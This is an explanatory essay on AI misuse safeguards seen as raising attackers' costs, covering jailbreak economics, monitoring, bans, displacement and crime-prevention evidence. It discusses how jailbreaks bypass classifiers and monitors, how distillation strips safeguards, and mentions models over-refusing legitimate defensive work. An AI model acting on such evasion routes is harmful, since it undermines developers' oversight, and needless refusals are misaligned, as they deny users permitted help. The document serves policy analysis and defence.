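# Raising attackers' costs as the goal of AI misuse safeguards

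## What it means to raise attackers' costs instead of preventing misuse

AI misuse safeguards are measures that prevent people from using an AI model to do harm, or make it harder, for example when someone tries to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also screen inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close offenders' accounts. All of these measures sometimes fail. Some people think safeguards have failed if anyone can get harmful help from the model, while others think they have succeeded if getting that help takes so much time, money and skill, and carries such a risk of exposure, that most would-be attackers give up or get caught.

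### A harmful request and what stands in its way

Suppose a person with no laboratory training asks a commercial chat assistant for step-by-step help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses, because its developer has trained it on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Someone who was only half serious stops there. A more persistent person has to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes in its report on frontier mitigations that refusal training changes a model's surface behavior but not its underlying capabilities. Getting past this layer takes patience and some skill with prompts, but not much else.

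Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they judge harmful, make the attacker's job harder. The attacker now needs an input that passes one screen and still draws a useful answer from the model, and that answer has to pass another screen. If an attempt fails at any point, even narrowly, the attacker has to start again. Developers can also choose how strict the classifiers should be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model the company had released that June, describes a "safety margin" in which Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets a little way past them reaches only harmless material. The margin also means that some honest users have their requests refused.

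An attacker who gets part of an answer may still be detected later, because developers also analyze past usage with automated systems that flag conversations and, in some cases, human reviewers who read them. The Frontier Model Forum considers human review harder to exploit than automated checks, at least for now, but it is slow, hard to scale and raises privacy concerns. Monitoring mainly increases the attacker's risk of exposure, since every failed attempt leaves a record. Once the developer discovers a working jailbreak, it can also train a classifier to detect the method, so an attacker halfway through a project of several months may have to find another method.

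The provider can then ban the account. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a trade-site summary of Anthropic's practice, lists warnings and terminations for repeated violations, along with blocks on fraudulent account creation. How much a ban hinders an attacker depends on what they need to open a new account. An attacker who needs only an email address loses a few minutes. If the provider verifies identity, the attacker must use someone else's identity or risk using their own, and the Frontier Model Forum says that developers may take severe cases to law enforcement.

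Developers apply some safeguards before anyone uses the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists training data filtering and pre-release model evaluation alongside refusal training, monitoring and access control. Filtering differs from the others because it is meant to reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge the model has.

Defense in depth means using several imperfect safeguards together, so that an attacker must pass them all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies this idea to how the company trains and deploys its models, so that if one layer fails, others may prevent the harm, limit it or raise the alarm. Ben Hayum's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the hypothetical example of five layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks. If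 the layers fail independently, an attack passes all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

That figure assumes that the layers fail independently. If an attack that gets past one layer tends to get past the others too, the true number could be anything up to 10 percent, the failure rate of a single layer. The figure is also the chance per attempt, so someone who could make 100,000 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to care about bans even where replacement accounts are cheap, since bans limit the number of attempts.

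### Prevention and cost-raising as standards

A system meets the prevention standard if its safeguards stop every attacker from getting help with any request in some defined harmful set. One verified counterexample shows that a system falls short. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so none of those systems met the standard.

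A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, so an attacker with a long project may need a new one at each step, whereas a universal jailbreak only has to be found once. Researchers define "universal" differently. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least a set fraction of the requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has a stricter definition, which requires a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. All else equal, a jailbreak that meets the looser definition will be easier to find, so a reported cost is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

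Harmful help should be judged by uplift, meaning how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success above what other available tools allow. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because a count of compliant answers does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. The Frontier Model Forum has built uplift into a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* illustrates the bottom of the scale with an attack that floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals can already buy that service, so a jailbreak that only reproduces it scores zero for capability gain. As freely available tools improve, the same jailbreak offers less uplift.

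Safeguards meet the cost-raising standard when getting past them takes more time, money, computation or skill, or carries a greater risk of detection, than most attackers will accept. Together, these burdens are called the evasion cost. This wording is too loose, because a developer can call any bypass expensive. To apply the standard, a developer needs to specify a group of attackers, measure their evasion cost and estimate how much of it they will tolerate.

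*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how one might model the effect of safeguards on novices, using two curves and a distribution. The first curve relates the time an actor spends evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests the actor gets answered. The second relates the time a novice spends on the whole misuse attempt to the probability of success. The distribution describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Suppose the safeguards add four weeks to a project. Novices willing to spend only three weeks drop out, while those willing to spend three months may continue with less time for the rest of the work and a lower chance of success. The safeguards prevent some harm in both cases, although a determined person could still get every answer.

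Developers use the language of both prevention and raising attackers' costs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a strategy that "aims to prevent threat actors from accessing dangerous capabilities". That sounds like prevention, but the measures it lists, such as monitoring and access restrictions, are fallible. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required that the risks of highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized" before deployment, which is a test of how much risk remains. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* is the most explicit about raising costs. It says the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch those that succeed.

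### Who can bear which costs

ARI divides the burden on an attacker into difficulty, expense and risk. An attack is difficult if the attacker has to get past several barriers, as when a stolen password is useless without the right device and network. Expense can make an attack unprofitable. ARI's example is unemployment insurance fraud, which requires buying fake identities and forging pay stubs. ARI illustrates risk with burglary, where breaking one window is simple but a person who keeps doing it will probably encounter the police.

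Refusal training and classifiers mostly add difficulty, while failed attempts and replacement accounts add expense. Safeguards are weakest at increasing attackers' risk. ARI acknowledges that layered defenses raise the difficulty and cost of an attack but not the risk of punishment. A blocked prompt does not by itself send anyone to prison. Monitoring can deter attackers only if someone can connect the account to a person and an authority is willing and able to act against that person.

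How much these burdens matter depends on the attacker. A novice has little relevant expertise and a small budget, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* limits to $30,000. Profit-seeking criminals have some skill, or can hire people who do, and treat obstacles as business expenses. Well-resourced attackers are state programs or organized groups with specialists, money and months or years to work.

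A jailbreak might need 100 hours of skilled work. A novice lacks the skill and may achieve nothing in 100 hours. A criminal who can hire the skill at $100 an hour would pay $10,000, which is reasonable if the scheme should bring in $200,000 but not if it should bring in $5,000. A state program would need two and a half weeks of one employee's time. An identity check may likewise deter a novice who would have to use a real name, but a criminal can buy a stolen identity and a state can issue false papers. The effect of monitoring is harder to predict. A state program that cares about secrecy might fear a foreign company's logs more than a petty fraudster does, and avoid the service altogether.

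These figures assume that each attacker has to discover the jailbreak. Once somebody publishes it, a novice may be able to copy it in a few minutes instead of spending 100 hours they could not have managed. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks therefore includes "discoverability", with a high score for techniques already widely known and available online. A safeguard that takes experts thousands of hours to break protects against novices only as long as the experts' results stay private or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

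Obstructed attackers can also switch to another tool, target or method. This is called displacement, and it limits what any one developer can achieve. The research group FAR.AI subtitled its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". That is right for attackers who know about the weakest model, can access it and would get equally good help from it. If the alternative is worse, displacement still leaves attackers worse off.

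### The case that cost-raising stops the wrong people

A safeguard that stops only weak attackers may leave most of the danger in place. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model still needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and secrecy. The people most likely to obtain all of these are the same people who have the resources to get past the safeguards, and many of the novices the safeguards stop would have failed anyway. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop nearly everyone who tries to misuse the model, even though they have barely changed the chance of a catastrophe.

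Developers' own documents partly support the objection. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a tier of stricter safeguards and security, for Claude Opus 4. According to extracts collected by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic excluded state attackers from the standard's scope unless they used methods that were not new, and said the deployment measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks. Capable attackers also have an option that novices lack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how an actor can use a protected model's outputs to train a second model with similar capabilities and none of the safeguards. After that, the difficulty of evading the original model's safeguards no longer matters to the actor.

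Meanwhile, the restrictions bind people who follow the rules. In *The safety penalty*, Cisco Talos, a security company's research arm, complains that security teams lose time when a model refuses legitimate defensive work, while their adversaries were never bound by the vendor's policies. If this is typical in cybersecurity, a safeguard could leave defenders worse off relative to the attackers who matter most.

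The main reply is that safeguards do the most good where the model would have made the most difference. A novice may gain a lot from a chatbot, while a state program already employs experts and may gain little. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, justified its protections by saying that a model which helps people make such weapons "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause the damage. On this argument, the danger from states existed before the model and calls for other remedies.

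Both arguments can be sound, and which matters more depends on how many attackers of each kind there are and how likely they are to succeed. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with an unprotected model, and five capable groups each have a 1 in 50 chance. Each population then contributes 0.1 expected disasters, and safeguards that stop 90 percent of the novices and none of the groups cut the total by 45 percent. If each novice's chance were 1 in 100,000 instead, the same safeguards would cut the total by about 8 percent, and the objection would be nearly right. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold disagreement about novices' chances is plausible.

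### What evidence would decide the matter

The cost of a bypass is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Developers can have a red team, people who attack a system to find weaknesses that need fixing, record the hours or dollars they spend. The result is informative about misuse only when compared with an estimate of what each group of attackers can spend. A cost of $50,000 would rule out novices under the $30,000 definition, as long as nobody sells or publishes the method, but it would hardly hinder a state.

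Measuring uplift requires experiments in which people attempt relevant tasks with and without a model's help. If novices with an unrestricted model do no better than novices with a search engine, the safeguards have little to prevent in their case. Large gains for novices would support the reply to the objection, while large gains for experts would strengthen the objection, because the attackers most able to bypass the safeguards would also gain the most from doing so.

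Displacement is harder to observe, since a developer that bans an account usually can't see what its owner does next. Studies of how offenders in other fields responded to obstacles can help, as can reported cases of AI misuse, which give some idea of who tries, how skilled they are and which models they choose. But reported cases overrepresent attackers who got caught, so a shortage of known state cases would be weak evidence that states aren't misusing AI.

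Safeguards that only delay capable attackers can also help. An attack delayed by a year, for example, may fail if vaccines, software repairs or screening of DNA orders improve enough in that time. If nothing improves, the delay does little more than postpone the harm.

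## The economic theory of when a higher cost stops an attacker

Engineers judged defenses by the cost of breaking them long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) borrowed a principle from analysts of physical security, who compared the cost of getting past a protective measure with a potential attacker's resources. Security engineers call that cost the work factor. It doesn't show whether a measure is likely to stop an attacker unless the attacker's resources are also known.

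Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Someone who has to type guesses at a terminal, one every five seconds, needs about 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A computer that tests a million passwords a second needs less than half a second. The password may therefore be adequate against the typist but nearly worthless against a military intruder with a large computer.

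Saltzer and Schroeder nevertheless thought that the principle applied "only imperfectly" to computers. It is possible to calculate how long it takes to try every password, but many protections can't be defeated by trying every possibility. Attackers defeat them by finding a mistake in how they were built, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take.

Jailbreaks are more like these mistakes than like passwords. If a red team needs 1,000 hours to find one, the developer knows only how long that search took. Another group with a different idea might need ten hours. The figure is still useful evidence, especially if several skilled teams fail independently, but it doesn't establish a minimum effort for attackers as counting the possible passwords does.

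Looking back at the 1975 principles, Smith (2012) found that most analysts had come to accept work factor after all, because they had gained enough experience with other kinds of flaws to apply it more widely. He also warned that it is hard to compare the effort behind different attacks, such as guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for jailbreaks by measuring the computation each method uses. They argue that defenders should aim for a cost that deters realistic attackers rather than for perfect robustness. However, their scale omits other parts of evasion cost, such as an attacker's skill and risk of arrest.

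### Attackers who want a profit

Whether anyone will pay the cost of an attack depends on what they get for it. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the condition for criminals who want money: their average gain must exceed their cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into cash. Herley leaves out punishment, which matters for judging monitoring and bans. With punishment added, a profit-seeking attacker goes ahead if

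pB > C + qS

where p is the chance of success, B the gain from success, C the cost of the attack, q the chance of getting caught and S the penalty, expressed in money.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000 and has a 20 percent chance of working, so the expected gain is $10,000. It costs $3,000 to attempt. The fraudster has a 2 percent chance of getting caught and would pay $100,000 to avoid the penalty, which adds $2,000 to the expected cost. That leaves an expected profit of $5,000, so the fraud is worth attempting. Safeguards could remove that profit by adding $5,000 to the cost of an attempt, halving the chance of success, or raising the chance of getting caught to 7 percent. Smaller changes can also remove it in combination, which is an argument for defense in depth even when no single layer is strong. For example, if the cost of an attempt rises to $5,000, the chance of success falls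 to 16 percent, and the chance of getting caught rises to 3 percent, the expected gain and expected cost are both $8,000.

Detection does little to deter an attacker if the penalty is small. When a developer only closes the account, the penalty S is roughly the price of opening another one. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related principle called compromise recording, in which a system reliably records break-ins that it can't prevent. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, since a thief can get the papers but can't hide the damage. They doubted that it would work well in computers, because a clever intruder could alter the records. This is less of a concern for hosted AI models, because users normally can't access the provider's logs.

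Attackers' beliefs about these quantities matter as much as the true values. Monitoring can't deter people who haven't heard of it, though it can still catch them. But a developer that explains exactly what its monitors look for helps attackers avoid them. Saltzer and Schroeder favored open designs, but acknowledged the opposing view that secrecy makes attacks harder, especially by raising the risk of detection. A developer could disclose that it monitors and refers cases to the police, while keeping the details private.

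The condition also compares attacking only with doing nothing. An attacker who has another way to make money will switch as soon as that pays better, which may happen well before the original attack becomes unprofitable.

### Attackers with a fixed aim

Some attackers aren't trying to make money. A group that wants to cause mass death, or an agency under orders to get into a particular network, has a fixed aim and may value success more than anything it could spend. Herley notes that the profit condition would not constrain an attacker whose gain was infinite. A finite gain has the same effect if it is large enough that pB exceeds any cost the attacker could pay.

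A higher cost then stops the attacker only when evasion takes more money, time or skill than they have. Suppose a group has $30,000, the limit for a novice in the safeguards safety case described earlier, and needs $18,000 of it for other expenses. That leaves $12,000 for getting past the safeguards. The group can still pay if the cost of evasion rises twentyfold, from $500 to $10,000, but not if it rises to $13,000. The fraudster in the earlier example, by contrast, would have given up at an extra $5,000.

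Time and skill work in a similar way, and money can sometimes substitute for them. A group that can't find a jailbreak could hire someone who can. But hiring people for a biological weapons project means telling outsiders about it, or at least raising their suspicions, so a plotter with enough money may still be unable to hire the skill safely.

For these attackers, the timing of detection matters more than punishment. Someone who expects to die in the attack, or is willing to spend life in prison, won't be deterred by S. An arrest before the attack still prevents it, so monitoring can lower p even when it doesn't deter the attacker. A log that investigators use only after the attack neither deters these attackers nor lowers p.

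Few real attackers fit the fixed-aim description perfectly. Some will settle for a simpler attack if the original becomes too difficult, and those who persist will have less money and time for the rest of the project. Still, the number of fixed-aim attackers a safeguard stops depends on how many have limits between the old cost and the new one, so a reported tenfold increase in evasion cost doesn't by itself show that the safeguard stopped anyone.

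### What happens when attackers share a jailbreak

Attackers who share a reusable jailbreak can also share the cost of finding it. If it costs F to discover, n people use it and each use costs a further m, the average cost per user, with one use each, is

F/n + m

Suppose the discovery cost F is $14,000. A single user pays all of it, but if 1,000 people use the jailbreak, it averages $14 each, not counting m. As n grows, the average total cost approaches m. A safeguard that is very expensive to break the first time may therefore add little to the cost of the thousandth attack.

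The average can even overstate what later users bear. If the discoverer sells the jailbreak, later users pay the seller's price. If a hobbyist posts it for free, they bear only m, and the hobbyist, who may have had no harmful purpose, has borne F. Attackers can also sometimes save part of F by developing a jailbreak on one model and trying it on another. This worked in about 15 percent of cases when Ehghaghi and colleagues tested it on small open models.

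Herley's work on internet crime shows why m matters so much. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. Spam is scalable because sending another million messages costs almost nothing. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported his explanation at a 2010 workshop that rewards from such attacks grow in proportion to the number of targets while costs grow more slowly, so criminals attack everyone as often as possible. A cost that the attacker has to pay again for each target makes the total rise with the number of targets. With F = $14,000 and m = $20, 1,000 attacks cost $34,000 and 2,000 attacks cost $54,000. At larger numbers, the $20 per attack makes up most of the total, so doubling the number of attacks nearly doubles the cost.

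Developers can raise m by verifying identities, limiting how much each account can do, and banning accounts so that users must keep replacing them. Narrow jailbreaks also have a high m, since attackers must rework them for new requests. Herley suggests two precedents from computer security. One is a proposal to charge a small fee per email to discourage spam. The other is address space layout randomization, which rearranges a program's memory so that one prepared attack no longer works on every machine.

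Fast repair works on n. Suppose the $14,000 jailbreak gains ten new users a day until the developer fixes the weakness:

| Days until repair | Users reached | Discovery cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | $14 |
| 10 | 100 | $140 |
| 1 | 10 | $1,400 |

If the jailbreak is worth $500 to each user and m is $20, a seller can charge at most $480 and needs 30 buyers to recover the $14,000. That takes three days, so the search loses money if the developer always fixes jailbreaks within two days. This assumes that the next jailbreak costs as much to find as the last one. If the developer blocks only the exact method and a small variation gets through, finding the replacement may cost almost nothing.

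Repairing jailbreaks also raises costs for an attacker who never shares them. A 90-day project that loses its jailbreak every 30 days needs three of them, at a total of $42,000, which is more than the novice's $30,000. But a developer may take much longer to notice a jailbreak that only one careful person uses. Herley similarly points out that scalable attacks are hard to hide because they reach so many people. An attacker can share a jailbreak to spread the discovery cost across many users, but it is then hard to keep the jailbreak quiet for long.

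Ordinary software provides some evidence about the effect of faster repair. Ransbotham and Mitra, in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), used security alerts from 2006 and 2007 at 960 clients of a US security company to compare flaws that researchers announced publicly at once with flaws that they first reported privately. They expected an immediate announcement to start a race in which defenders installed protections quickly, leaving attackers less time to use the flaw. Immediate announcement did slightly reduce the total volume of attacks. Attacks also spread sooner, as predicted, but they reached slightly more of the target systems, when the prediction was fewer. Because the announcement informed both attackers and defenders, the study can't isolate the effect of faster repair. Hosted AI models should be a more favorable case, since the developer can change the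 safeguards for every user at once, though it can't do so for models that people have already downloaded.

### Why attacks that are possible may not pay

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year because someone who attacks people en masse has to make money across all of them. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The common view that security is only as strong as its weakest link, because an attacker will find whichever defense is easiest to beat, doesn't fully explain the lack of harm, since it implies that criminals should have robbed nearly everyone with a bad password.

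Suppose, for example, that each name costs $2 to find and one name in 10,000 opens an account worth $1,000. A criminal who researched a million people would spend $2 million to take $100,000, so the attack isn't worth attempting. A hundred of those people would be easy to rob, but they escape because the criminal can't tell in advance who they are.

Finding the right victims is often harder than breaking in. Herley gives the example of a criminal who needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even, when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The criminal must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. Getting the money out is also hard. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves depend on "money mules", who receive a transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't recover. Each mule is usable only once or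 twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. The evidence is old, and ransomware has since given criminals a better way to get paid, but they still have to find targets and collect the money.

Many of the costs that protect ordinary people are labor costs, and language models can do some of that labor. Suppose a personalized scam brings in an average of $2 per person approached, counting failures. If researching and writing to each person takes $20 of human work, nobody will do it on a large scale. If an unprotected model cuts that to 10 cents, it pays to approach everyone. Safeguards would only have to push the cost back above $2 to make the scam unprofitable again, which is much easier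 than preventing every misuse. This assumes that the criminals can't get the same work done for 10 cents elsewhere.

Raising attackers' costs is less effective at protecting richer targets. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that criminals who put effort into each victim reach fewer people, so they must choose victims of higher than average value. An extra $20 would hardly matter to a criminal preparing a $100,000 fraud against one company. Higher costs can therefore stop most low-value scams while doing little to prevent the most lucrative ones.

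### Harms that need few answers and harms that need many

Herley's analysis covers only crime for money, and most of it doesn't apply to a biological attack. The attacker doesn't have to search a large population for profitable victims or turn anything into cash, and a single success may be enough. In an online forum exchange about robustness and catastrophic misuse, from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, participants compared the two kinds of attacker by how many answers each needs.

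One participant thought that safeguards could prevent catastrophic misuse even if models became no more resistant to jailbreaks than they already were. He assumed that bioterrorists would be a small team without top experts and would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which would probably take hundreds of answers and possibly thousands. Cybercrime already employs thousands or tens of thousands of skilled people, so unless a model is far better than they are, it would mainly make their labor cheaper. He suggested that keeping the number of harmful answers below 100,000 might be enough to keep cybercrime damage below $100 million, which works out to $1,000 of damage per answer.

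On these estimates, harmful answers that get past safeguards matter much more in biology than in cybercrime. A thousand such answers a year would cause around $1 million in damage if used for cybercrime, but could supply several biological projects. Society would also have a chance to notice a wave of cybercrime and tighten access before the damage became extreme.

His plan for biology relied on detection. The developer would remove dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate model to people who needed it, after checking their passports. Several automated monitors would examine each request, human experts would review the most suspicious ones, and the developer would ban offenders and report them to the FBI. Attackers wouldn't learn which requests had raised suspicion until it was too late, so they couldn't refine their methods by trial and error.

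Under this plan, even a weak monitor could be effective. If an attacker needs 100 answers and the monitor has an independent 5 percent chance of flagging each request, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. That chance falls to 79 percent if the attacker needs 30 answers, 40 percent for ten and 5 percent for one. The participant acknowledged that an attacker might need only one to 30 answers if the model occasionally gave extremely good ones. He doubted that this kind of help would matter much, but recognized that the disagreement might depend on whether it does.

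The assumption of independence is weak here too, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time, making 100 questions hardly riskier than one. The reviewers also have to act before the attacker has collected the answers. With 200 separate attackers, each with a 0.6 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70 percent. To deal with large numbers of attackers, the participant said developers should shut down the biology model or pay for more human review once the FBI had more than three open investigations.

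The main reply in the exchange concerned the defender's costs. Automated monitors can be attacked, and if they are unreliable, the developer has to pay people to read more of the traffic. For a $20 monthly subscription with 300 requests, at 15 seconds per request, reading everything would cost $6.25 per user at wages of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. With more robust monitors, the developer could safely discard most of the traffic and avoid most of this expense. The critic also pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the proposed defenses. Both participants agreed that greater robustness would help and disagreed mostly about how much was necessary.

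Counting answers is harder with AI agents, which can work for hours on a single instruction. One request to an agent may produce as much help as hundreds of questions to a chat assistant. A developer using this argument today would have to monitor the agent's steps and count those instead of the user's messages.

Suppose safeguards add $10 to the cost of every harmful answer. A biological project that needs 300 answers then pays $3,000, a tenth of the novice's budget, and probably continues. A criminal operation that needs 100,000 answers pays $1 million, and whether it continues depends on what each answer earns. If criminals collect a tenth of the $1,000 in damage each answer causes, they make $100 per answer and can afford the extra $10, but a scam that earns $2 per answer has to stop. Adding cost per answer therefore works better against cybercrime than against biological attacks, though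 mainly against cybercrime that relies on many answers and earns little from each.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed for a jailbreak varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm within a single model. A developer could try to use such differences by making the most dangerous help the hardest to get. This is easier in biology than in cybersecurity. Relatively few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous biological information, so a developer can feasibly check their identities and review their requests. In cybersecurity, defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and coding ability is part of what makes a general model useful.

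If safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts at fraud or at causing a pandemic, and the stopped attempts are otherwise like those that get through, expected harm in that domain falls by 90 percent. When the attempts are many small frauds, the remaining losses are fairly predictable, and developers can learn from them and adjust. But a tenth of the original pandemic risk may still be intolerable, and the first failure could be a catastrophe.

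Whether a higher cost stops an attacker depends more on the attacker's motive and the number of answers they need from the AI than on whether the attack involves biology or computers. A state agency trying to break into a particular power company's network has a fixed aim, can pay for skilled staff and may need few answers. An extra $10 or even $10,000 would make little difference to it. A novice attempting a biological attack also has a fixed aim but may run out of skill, time or money. If the project requires hundreds of answers, each one also gives the developer another chance to notice.

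## Whether obstacles deter or displace offenders in studies of crime and terrorism

Criminologists have studied for decades what people do when a crime becomes harder to commit. Much of their evidence comes from situational crime prevention, an approach that changes the settings in which crimes happen rather than trying to reform offenders. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it as measures that target a highly specific kind of crime and make it more difficult, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. The idea came partly from British government research on young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. In that research, whether a youth ran away from a training school seemed to depend more on how the staff ran the school than on his personality or background.

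Clarke thinks the approach can work against every kind of crime, because even determined offenders take some account of risk and difficulty. He cites drops in robberies at fortified post offices and in obscene phone calls in New Jersey after Caller ID threatened callers' anonymity, and he credits baggage screening with nearly eliminating aircraft hijackings. But his book is a collection of successes, so it is better evidence that obstacles can work than of how often they do.

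*Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) describes the standard objection to obstacles, which is that they only suppress the impulse to offend, and it then comes out on another occasion, perhaps more harmfully. Criminologists call this displacement, and *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) lists five types, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of offense. Guerette calls displacement "benign" when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when it does more. Obstacles can also produce what criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, reducing crime they weren't aimed at, for instance because offenders overestimate how far the new security extends.

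### Displacement in 102 evaluations

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both effects in more than 200 evaluations of situational measures. They found 102 evaluations that examined displacement or diffusion, or at least gave enough data to do so. Many of these looked for more than one kind of displacement, so the 102 evaluations contained 574 separate checks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was consistent with displacement or diffusion. The breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* covers 572 checks:

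| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 percent is the share of checks in which some crime moved, so it doesn't mean that 26 percent of the blocked crimes happened elsewhere. A check in which a tenth of the burglaries moved to the next street counts the same as one in which all of them did.

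To estimate how much crime was displaced, Guerette and Bowers used 13 studies that counted crimes in the protected area, a nearby area and a separate control area. The control area shows how crime would probably have changed without the measure. If the protected area has 100 fewer crimes than expected and the nearby area has 50 more, the measure displaced 50 crimes and prevented 50. Where crime did move in these studies, the increase nearby was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so on average the measures still prevented crime.

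The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions. The evaluations may also have missed offenders who moved to another police district or to internet fraud, which is harder to detect. Nearly half of the checks were for displacement to another place. Only 49 were for a change of method, which is the closest match to an attacker switching AI models, and 11 of those found displacement. The evidence about how often people change tools is therefore weak.

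The evidence is more informative about which offenders are displaced. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals, people with drug addictions and people who offend for money are more likely to find another crime, while opportunists are more likely to stop. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know. When the authorities closed streets and increased policing around a London prostitution market, many of the women gave up prostitution, which they had entered only because it was an easy way to make money. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced check fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to any of a range of other likely crimes.

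### Compulsory engine immobilizers

An engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key isn't in the ignition, which prevents thieves from hot-wiring it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule as a natural experiment. Under the rule, a car had the device because of when it was built. This matters because owners who choose to buy security may face different risks from owners who don't.

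Van Ours and Vollaard used Dutch records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008 to calculate theft rates for 24 common models. Each of their 3,597 observations was the theft rate for cars of one model and age in one year. Manufacturers made engine immobilisers standard at different times between 1995 and 1998, so van Ours and Vollaard could separate the device's effect from those of the calendar year, the car's age, the model and the year of manufacture.

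Protected cars had an estimated 72 percent lower risk of theft than unprotected ones. This comparison exaggerates the benefit if thieves who gave up on protected cars stole more of the others. Theft rates for unprotected cars rose by an estimated 26 percent after protected cars of the same model went on sale. Allowing for this displacement, the estimated net reduction was 46 percent. The true increase in thefts of unprotected cars could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 50 percent.

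These percentages are also slightly misleading because the model estimates changes in the logarithm of the theft rate. Converted exactly, the 72 percent reduction becomes 51 percent, the 26 percent increase becomes 30 percent and the net reduction becomes 37 percent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40 percent. It also estimates that preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars, at 50 euros each. That comes to 1,700 euros, compared with a cost to society of about 6,600 euros per vehicle theft, according to an estimate cited in the working paper.

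Van Ours and Vollaard treat the net figure as the fall in total car theft, but their model compares protected cars with unprotected cars before any displacement, so the extra thefts of older cars still need to be subtracted. Suppose protected cars have 40 percent fewer thefts and unprotected cars have 30 percent more. If each group would otherwise have had half of all thefts, the total falls by only 5 percent. If protected cars would have had nine-tenths of them, it falls by 33 percent. The fall in total theft therefore depends heavily on how many cars are protected. Twenty years after immobilizers came on the market, almost 90 percent of Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third in the United States, which did not require them.

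The device worked best on cheap cars, which tend to attract joyriders and people who want a ride home after a night out. Executive cars had about four times the theft rate of the smallest city cars, but their estimated reduction in theft was only 16 percent before conversion, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professional thieves had more reason to steal the keys to these cars or haul them away on a truck.

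Thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the immobilizer itself, by reprogramming the car's electronics, which required preparation and technical knowledge. Motorcycle theft fell during the period, so there was no sign that car thieves had switched to motorcycles, though van Ours and Vollaard didn't examine other crimes.

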